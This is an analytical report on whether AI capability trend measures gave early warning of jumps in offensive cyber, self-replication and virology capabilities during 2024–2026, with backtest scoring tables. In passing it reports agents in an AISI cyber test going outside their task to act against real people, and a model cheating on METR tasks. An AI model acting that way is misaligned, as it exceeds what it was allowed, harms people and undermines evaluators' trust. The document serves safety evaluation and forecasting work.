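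Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the real world is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run a copy. They didn't test this at scale, so there is still no date for a jump in real-world replication, and without one we can't measure how much warning early measures of agency would have given.

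## Offensive cyber, 2025 to 2026: results above two successive trend lines

Several groups have measured hacking skill in time horizons, the unit METR uses for software tasks, so cyber allows a more direct comparison than virology or replication. Their estimates of how fast the cyber horizon was growing kept changing. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above even the faster trend.

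### Four estimates in under a year

In July 2025 Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five sets of cyber and command-line exercises. The tasks would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The best models' 50% horizon was about six minutes and had been doubling roughly every five months. METR's software horizon was about ten times longer. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so an official who took both figures literally would have concluded that cyber trailed software by about 17 months.

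The six-minute figure was uncertain. Peters paid for the tests personally, ran each model once per task and capped the longer exercises at 25 tool calls. He used AI systems to help estimate most of the human times. For the hardest tasks, he used the time of the first team to solve each one in competition. Such elite teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired, so using their times makes the models look worse. Six minutes also falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. If cyber tasks behave the same way, a slightly better model could have scored a horizon several times longer.

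By November 2025 the evidence was mixed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute then estimated a doubling time of eight months, which implies growth of only 30% in three months. In an update the same month, Peters listed much faster gains on individual tests. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% of OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag tasks, up from 27% for GPT-5 in August. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, the score rose from 40% to 80%.

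AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time followed in February 2026 and covered the period since late 2024. The estimate was internal, so outsiders couldn't have used it at the time. AISI calculates the horizon at 80% reliability and gives models 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold for one that doubles every eight months.

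Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, published a larger study in spring 2026, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. Both models were above the fitted trend lines, according to 4o4-ai's summary of Jack Clark's newsletter.

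Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, far more than anyone thought had happened in under a year. At Lyptus's pace, fewer than two would have happened in the ten months between o3 and Opus 4.6. The rest probably come from better measurements of how long the tasks take humans, bigger budgets and different tasks. The studies therefore agree fairly well on the pace of progress, but their estimates of the level, which a warning rule depends on, differ by a factor of about ten.

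### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. AISI's suite had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token cap.

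Neither earlier trend would have predicted this. AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. Six months later, the older trend would give under half an hour and the newer one about 40 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at the time, but even starting from a horizon four times as long, the newer trend gives less than three hours. The token budget can't explain the jump either, because AISI kept it fixed.

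AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Both ranges AISI was using are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network. No model had completed either one before Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
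| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's first result as 2 of 10. With ten runs each, the 95% interval is 11% to 60% for three successes and 31% to 83% for six, so these results can't reliably rank the models. The change from no completions to several is harder to attribute to chance.

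Anthropic also underestimated how quickly competitors would catch up. According to Axios, Anthropic expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, but AISI reported GPT-5.5's result about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

The two versions of Mythos Preview make the jump harder to date. AISI notes that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model, but a backtest normally uses one release date and one level of ability for each model.

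### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI tried to put a number on the jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score, using a modified version of the method behind its general index, the ECI. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a weakness. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and converted each model's distance from that line into time:

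$$\text{months ahead} = \frac{S - T}{m}$$

Here $S$ is the model's score, $T$ is the trend's value on the model's release date, and $m$ is the trend's gain per month. If the trend stands at 150 and gains 1.5 points a month, a model that scores 160.5 is seven months ahead.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Someone planning from the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027.

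Epoch AI published this calculation in June. Nobody could have made it in April, because it depends partly on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests of exploit development that came out after the first comparisons of the models. The older tests were close to saturation, so much of the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 didn't show up in their scores. Some early comparisons also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that actually was about as good as GPT-5.5.

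Epoch AI also had to make judgement calls, such as setting ExploitGym's highest achievable score at 65% because many of the software flaws it contains probably can't give an attacker full control. The result changed little with any ceiling of 50% or more. The index is good evidence of a trend break, but the size of the break is uncertain.

### Exploiting weaknesses and finding them

Anthropic had announced a leap in both vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) and exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). The evidence for the leap in exploit development is much stronger. Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* cites a direct comparison on one version of the Firefox browser, where Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits and Mythos produced 181.

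The most striking evidence on discovery is the number of flaws companies reported. Together, 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much money.

Firefox's security fixes give some idea of how much the model and the software each contributed. Mozilla fixed about 25 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025. With Opus 4.6 and new software to direct it, the figure rose to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, and in April it reached 423. Wiblin attributes about 234 of April's fixes to Mythos working with that software, and concludes that the model and the software both mattered a lot.

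The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Recognising them is probably easier than finding them in a large codebase, but the result suggests that discovery was less of a leap. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

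Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many benchmarks and was released without causing a disaster. Wiblin replied that safeguards, slow-moving criminals or undetected breaches could explain this, and that two equally capable models would be more worrying than one. He gave a 50% chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities, and withdrew his earlier claim that it could break into almost any computer on Earth.

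Later events partly support both sides. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

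Among hazard tests, the best predictor of ordinary attacks may therefore be a leading closed model's score from a few months earlier. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. Lyptus put the average lag of open models at 5.7 months.

### How far cyber trailed software

An official could have tried to use the software horizon to forecast the cyber horizon. Opus 4.6 is the best model for this because it had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 3.2 hours on Lyptus's cyber tasks. The gap is $\log_2(12/3.2)$, or 1.9 doublings. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, the cyber horizon trailed the software horizon by about 11 months.

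That estimate depends heavily on the inputs. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Figures used | Software horizon | Cyber horizon | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 12 hours | 3.2 hours | 11 months |
| METR's private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.2 hours | 7 months |
| Low end of METR's 95% interval | 5.3 hours | 3.2 hours | 4 months |
| High end of METR's 95% interval | 66 hours | 3.2 hours | 25 months |
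| Larger token budget for cyber | 12 hours | 10.8 hours | Under 1 month |

The last row matters most. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens per task, the model's cyber horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. This increase of 1.8 doublings is nearly the whole gap between software and cyber. The table assumes that Opus 4.6 would have gained by the same factor. METR checks that models have enough tokens for its software tasks, so the 11-month lead may come mostly from the tighter token limit on the cyber tasks.

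Other results suggest that budgets matter this much. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured success on Cybench at different spending limits and found that success rose steadily with spending. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and expected scores to keep rising beyond that. It also found that recent models gained the most from larger budgets, so a trend measured under a fixed budget probably understates how fast a well-funded attacker's capabilities are growing.

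If the 11-month lead had been real, the best cyber horizon would have reached 12 hours around the start of 2027. Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest tasks in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 came out. AISI and Lyptus used different tasks, so this comparison isn't a strict test of the forecast. Still, an official who had relied on the forecast would have prepared far too late.

### Did the general measures see it coming?

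A simple alarm on the software horizon would have gone off before Mythos Preview for most reasonable thresholds. The table treats the first completion of The Last Ones as the jump and gives the months from each alarm to 7 April 2026. The last column counts from the day METR published the figure.

| Alarm level | Model that triggers it | Lead from release | Usable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | o3 | 12 months | 12 months |
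| 2 hours | GPT-5 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| 16 hours | Mythos Preview | 0 | −1 month |

Nobody had published a reason to connect any of these levels with completing a simulated network attack, so the lead times are less impressive than they look. The alarms also don't show that the trend break could have been anticipated. For that, the general measure would have had to rise unusually fast before the break.

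There is some evidence that the software time horizon gave early warning. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was about two and a half months ahead of the software trend, and METR published its first estimate of that horizon 46 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An official watching for unusual rises could have warned others then. But the rise may not have been real, since it disappears on METR's private tasks. Opus 4.6 was also above the cyber trend, so the software horizon may have provided no information that a cyber test didn't.

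Mythos Preview's software horizon was about what one would expect after Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* puts it at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have grown to about 16.6 hours by 7 April. Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (2026) had predicted 16 hours that same day from the model's general capability scores. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data, the doubling time for software at 80% reliability fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

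The measurement of general ability is too weak to support the conclusion that cyber ability rose above its trend while general ability stayed on trend. The software trend from before Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 11 hours for 7 April. A horizon of 55 hours would have been about ten months ahead of that trend, a bigger lead than Mythos Preview's seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. A horizon of 8.5 hours would have been about a month and a half behind the trend. METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, and the version Anthropic released was considerably better at cyber tasks. METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 when it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May.

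### The dispute over the ECI

Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview included the company's own version of the ECI, which adds private benchmarks. Anthropic's models followed a clear trend line on this index until Mythos Preview scored above it. Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's scale and argued that progress across the industry had not sped up. In his view, Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's on the index and Mythos Preview had moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis was meaningful.

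In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz accepts Naam's comparison but thinks a Claude model should be compared with the trend for earlier Claude models. Those models consistently underperformed on the index, so one that suddenly stopped doing so broke the trend. This seems like the right comparison for warning about what the next Claude model can do. An official who wants to know when anyone will reach a given level should instead look at the industry trend, which may not have broken.

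Later data haven't settled whether general progress sped up before Mythos Preview or jumped when it arrived. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced at roughly twice the earlier rate since October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). That could mean general progress began to accelerate six months before Mythos Preview. But dprkay redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper also fits quite well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

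As a warning, neither version would have helped. Anthropic published its ECI result along with the model, and METR's assessment came seven months later.

Commentators also disagree about whether the cyber jump was a break in the underlying skill. Scott Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that Cybench scores rose from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and that a test with a hard threshold can make steady progress look sudden. The Last Ones is such a test. If one mistake in its 32 steps ended the run, raising a model's reliability from 90% to 98% per step would raise its success rate from 3% to 52%.

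This could explain much of the change on the ranges. It doesn't easily explain Epoch AI's result, because that index combines many tests of different difficulty and still shows a break. An official may also care more about completed attacks than about the skill behind them, even if that skill improved smoothly.

### OpenAI's earlier warning

A warning specific to cyber did come about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On the day it released GPT-5.3 Codex, in early February 2026, OpenAI said it was treating a model as having "High" cyber capability for the first time and had switched on the matching safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber at around the same time.

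OpenAI made its announcement the day Opus 4.6 was released. That model would have triggered an alarm set at a software horizon of eight hours, but METR didn't publish the model's horizon until 15 days later, so OpenAI's warning gave slightly more usable notice. OpenAI also named the hazard, which readers couldn't have identified from a software horizon alone.

The classification was a fairly weak signal, though. OpenAI made it as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met its threshold. A company that does this regularly will raise many alarms that aren't followed by a jump. The classification also didn't indicate how large the next step would be, and Anthropic still expected to be at least six months ahead of its competitors.

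Tests that broke the hazard into parts were perhaps more informative. *Model Evaluation*, by the security firm Irregular, found that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate hacking skills but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in the firm's CyScenarioBench. Claude models likewise did well on the parts of replication at first without completing a full run, and complete runs later became common. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview later completed 29% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5, completed 37%. Someone who had seen the GPT-5.2-Codex result could reasonably have expected complete runs to follow, but could not have predicted when.

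### When tests run out of hard tasks

The general measure and the hazard test became hard to interpret at about the same time. METR calls figures above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 software tasks take at least that long. AISI's longest cyber task takes 12 hours.

Fitting a time horizon requires some failed tasks, because they show where the model's success rate starts to drop. Mythos Preview passed all six long tasks, but a model that could solve only 61% of tasks of that length would do the same about one time in twenty. Those six tasks alone therefore can't confirm an 80% horizon of eight hours, let alone show how much longer the horizon might be.

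Without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap lets AISI compare newer models with older ones, but only by making the newer ones look less capable than they are.

Saturation hinders measurement most when a trend breaks. If METR had had fifty tasks of 16 to 100 hours in April, it could have shown whether Mythos Preview was also months ahead of the trend on software tasks.

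### Harder tests and another jump

METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The older data implied a similar horizon, since 12 hours in early February, doubling every 131 days, becomes 40 hours in late September.

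Cyber evaluators have moved towards tests of exploit development and harder ranges. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American government institutes used ExploitBench in July to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI has also built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

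*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The network had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the NCSC called the result a major step change.

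The general measure rose smoothly through this jump, while the cyber result went from no successes to success on every attempt. METR published its update eleven days before AISI published the Zero Energy results, but well after people had begun using GPT-6 Astra. It is also uncertain how far the general measure had risen beforehand, because GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated its cheating.

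That summer, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says most of the work resumed around the start of October. The pause left a gap in the hazard record at about the time GPT-6 Astra appeared.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

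On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

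The closest published hazard test had given little reason to expect this. *CryptanalysisBench* (July 2026) tested whether models could break cryptographic schemes, including deliberately weakened versions. Mythos 5 solved 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks with two hours per task, and 47 with sixteen hours. With the extra time, it also broke nine more full-strength schemes, but mostly through programming faults. Attacks on the mathematics of full-strength schemes remained out of reach. The companies' newer models may be much better, and outsiders can't say how far the July result was from what followed without knowing which algorithms they weakened.

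No agentic measure pointed to cryptography either. METR's policy is to publish horizons for models once they are public, and these models were not public. A longer software horizon would have been hard to interpret anyway, because finding a new mathematical weakness may depend more on insight than on carrying out many steps. Such a task is also hard to place on METR's scale, which is based on how long experts take, because no expert has solved it.

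METR's assessment of Anthropic came closest to a general warning. It appeared a month before the announcement and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. An official could have taken that as a reason to expect surprises sooner, but the assessment did not indicate that the next one would be in cryptography.

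## Hits, misses and false alarms in the record so far

No published hazard test recorded the jump in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, so there is no date to compare a warning with. Twelve other jumps in virology, replication and cyber have usable dates. These are enough to score a simple warning rule and to show how much the score depends on who does the counting.

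### Scoring twelve jumps

The table gives results for two alarms, both based on METR's original time horizons. The first goes off when the best 50% horizon reaches one hour, which happened with o3 in April 2025, and the second when it reaches four hours, which happened with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Lead times are in months, from the release of the model that set off the alarm to the release of the first model known to make the jump.

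Lenient counting treats any alarm that came before the jump as a hit. Strict counting measures notice from the day METR published the horizon and requires between three and twelve months of it, because officials need time to act and an old alarm shouldn't count indefinitely. It also includes only four of the twelve jumps. The other eight are excluded because they involve yet another way of comparing models with virologists, cover only part of a replication, or record a rare success. Both sets of rules and all the verdicts are original to this scoring, and someone else could reasonably choose differently.

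| Jump | Date | Lead, 1-hour alarm | Lenient | Strict | Lead, 4-hour alarm | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology: median virologist | February 2024 | −14 | Miss | Miss | −21 | Miss | Miss |
| Virology: experts, text troubleshooting | Mid-2024 | −9 | Miss | – | −17 | Miss | – |
| Replication: copying on a prepared machine | July 2024 | −9 | Miss | – | −16 | Miss | – |
| Replication: 15 of 20 RepliBench families | February 2025 | −2 | Miss | – | −9 | Miss | – |
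| Virology: top team of virologists | April 2025 | 0 | Miss | – | −7 | Miss | – |
| Replication: any complete run | May 2025 | +1 | Hit | – | −6 | Miss | – |
| Virology: experts, image troubleshooting | Mid-2025 | +2 | Hit | – | −5 | Miss | – |
| Replication: over 60% on 11 RepliBench families | Summer 2025 | +3 | Hit | – | −4 | Miss | – |
| Virology: every virologist tested | Early 2026 | +10 | Hit | – | +3 | Hit | – |
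| Replication: complete runs more than half the time | February 2026 | +10 | Hit | Hit | +2 | Hit | Miss |
| Cyber: full attack on an undefended simulated network | April 2026 | +12 | Hit | Hit | +4 | Hit | Hit |
| Cyber: full attack on a hardened simulated network | September 2026 | +17 | Hit | Miss | +10 | Hit | Hit |

Under lenient counting, the one-hour alarm has seven hits out of twelve and the four-hour alarm has four. Under strict counting, each has two hits out of four, but on different jumps. The one-hour alarm had expired by the time a model broke into the hardened network, and the four-hour alarm gave only about seven weeks of usable notice before reliable replication.

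One of the strict hits depends on a few days' timing. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the one-hour alarm expired on 16 April. If the company had waited ten more days, the alarm would have scored one out of four.

The lenient totals are also less informative than they seem. Once the best horizon passes an hour, it stays above an hour, so every later jump automatically counts as a hit. The score of seven out of twelve means only that seven of these jumps came after 16 April 2025, and a warning issued on that date for no reason would have scored the same.

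### Why false alarms are hard to count

An indicator that keeps rising crosses a fixed threshold once, so it can produce at most one false alarm, which is too few to estimate a rate. Economic indicators rise and fall, so they can cross a threshold repeatedly, which makes false alarms easier to count. *What do EWIs tell us?*, from the Bank for International Settlements, judges early warning indicators (EWIs) of financial crises by whether a crisis follows within three years of a signal, and counts the signal as a false alarm if none does. It also sets two thresholds for each indicator, amber and red.

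A longer series of thresholds has a similar effect for time horizons. The next table uses the four jumps from the strict list. Each alarm has a twelve-month window starting at the model's release, and each hazard gets a separate verdict.

| Alarm level | Date | Virology | Replication | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | April 2025 | False alarm | Hit | Hit |
| 2 hours | August 2025 | False alarm | Hit | Hit |
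| 4 hours | November 2025 | False alarm | Hit | Hit |
| 8 hours | February 2026 | Open | Open | Hit |
| 16 hours | April 2026 | Open | Open | Hit |

The five alarms have so far produced eight hits and three false alarms, with four verdicts still pending. False alarms make up 27% of the eleven verdicts reached, but this figure is biased downward because a hit is counted on the day it happens, while a false alarm is counted only after a full year. For the three levels whose one-year windows have closed, the share is a third. All three false alarms are in virology, where models had passed the typical expert before any of these alarms sounded, so those three are better described as late than false.

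Each hazard needs a separate verdict because jumps have been so frequent. The longest gap between jumps in the first table is about seven months. If a jump in any hazard counted, an alarm raised on any day from February 2024 to the summer of 2026 would have been a hit.

The alternative to a ladder is an alarm that sounds when the horizon is well above its trend. Such an alarm can switch off again, but it may stay on if the trend is out of date, and then it works like a fixed threshold. For example, a rule could set the alarm at 40% above the old trend, which doubled every seven months, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes. The trend gives 66 minutes for o3's release date, so o3's measured 94 minutes sets off the alarm. By the release of Opus 4.5, the trend gives 138 minutes and the measured horizon is 289, so the gap has grown to 110% and the alarm is still sounding.

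When the trend is refitted to METR's later doubling time of 131 days, Opus 4.6 triggers a second alarm because it was about 50% above the new trend. It doesn't trigger one if only METR's private tasks are used. The total is therefore one or two alarms, still too few to estimate a rate.

### Did the virology scores raise a false alarm?

A hazard test that overstates the danger can cause a different kind of false alarm. By April 2025, o3 had outscored 94% of the virologists who took SecureBio's test. Ten weeks later, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, began a trial to find out whether models like o3 could help beginners do real laboratory work.

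*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 got the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 got the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

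Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. Superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%, while the virologists expected 40% and 30%. Hong and colleagues had planned the size of the trial around higher figures than the median forecast, 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

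The trial is much stronger evidence against the forecast success rate with AI than against the forecast benefit from AI. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 people would have been expected to succeed, and four or fewer successes would have been extremely unlikely. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio between the groups. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

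Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the transcripts, suggests that bad advice contributed to the poor result, along with beginners' lack of hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez and colleagues studied one core task that begins with a choice a computer can make. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had acted on a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage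 could be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original coding implied. The rate may be lower for the others, since people who choose well may also be better in the laboratory. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer give such bad advice.

If they are right, the virology scores were an early alarm rather than a false one. The forecasters would disagree, because after seeing the results they expected a success rate with AI of just 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the transcript analysis came out, and may have blamed too much of the failure on poor manual skill.

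### More positive results for novices

The UK AI Security Institute had reported a much larger benefit for novices. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of producing a feasible protocol as making one almost five times more likely, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, a success rate 2.7 times as high, which is still a large effect.

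*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides similar evidence. In the study, 57 novices worked on computer-based biology tests, including SecureBio's, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without.

These results are consistent with the laboratory trial if AI helps much more with writing and answering questions than with doing experiments. But the Institute also found in internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It published no success rates, so the finding is hard to weigh. Keener participants may have both used the model more and worked harder. In Active Site's trial, heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users. A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had too few participants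 to settle the matter.

### Capability and harm

An alarm can be right about what models can do and wrong about what will happen as a result. For example, anyone who predicted from the high RepliBench scores of summer 2025 that models would soon complete whole replication runs in a test would have been right within about seven months. The same scores gave much less support for predicting that models would start copying themselves across the internet.

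Safeguards that developers adopt as a precaution also count as alarms. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections, but had not established that the model was.

Five weeks later, participants in Active Site's trial began using Opus 4 and other models with their safety classifiers switched off, and did no better on the main outcome than people without AI. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out serious help to a would-be attacker. The trial could not rule that out either, since its results are consistent with a 2.6-fold improvement, so it does not show that ASL-3 was a false alarm. OpenAI's precautionary "High" rating for cyber in February 2026 was based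 on similarly incomplete evidence, and a large jump in cyber capability followed two months later.

Trials with human participants can also make a real danger look like a false alarm. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people were given a set of hacking challenges, and half of the participants had AI. Half of those with AI ran into refusals. The effect of AI on completing a whole attack was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants.

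RAND published the trial's results in late May 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic announced a model that could complete a simulated network attack without a human partner. The trial measured how much models from 2025 helped people. It was not designed to detect this jump, which came from a newer model acting alone.

Harm is also harder to score than capability because acting on a good warning may prevent the harm, which makes the warning look wrong. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* describes this problem for governments that act to avert a crisis. Evaluators can avoid it when measuring capability by testing the model with its safeguards off, but they have no such method for harm. If no attack follows a new safeguard, the safeguard may have worked, or nobody may have been planning an attack.

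### The noise-to-signal ratio

Economists who study currency crises have a standard way to combine hits and false alarms. *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) treats an indicator that crosses a threshold as a signal of a crisis within 24 months, and sets the thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises. Each month falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the indicator gave a signal and whether a crisis followed within 24 months.

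| | Crisis within the window | No crisis within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Signal on | $A$ | $B$ |
| Signal off | $C$ | $D$ |

The noise-to-signal ratio is then:

$$\text{noise-to-signal} = \frac{B/(B+D)}{A/(A+C)}$$

The ratio divides the share of calm months in which the signal was on by the share of pre-crisis months in which it was on. A perfect indicator scores 0, and one that is on equally often in both kinds of month scores 1, which means an official can't use it to judge whether a crisis is coming.

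Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, calculated the ratio for 87 currency crises. The best monthly indicator, the real exchange rate, scored 0.22, and a signal from it raised the chance of a crisis from 27% to 62%. The gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates scored 1.00. It had signalled before 86% of the crises, but it also gave so many false alarms that a signal left the chance of a crisis practically unchanged.

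The same calculation can be done for the one-hour alarm and the four strict jumps, with a twelve-month window. December 2025 is the last month whose window has closed, so the count for each hazard covers the 24 months from January 2024. The alarm is on in a given month if a model with a one-hour horizon was already out at the start of the month.

| Hazard | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
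| Virology | 0 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Replication | 8 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Cyber | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 4 | 44 |

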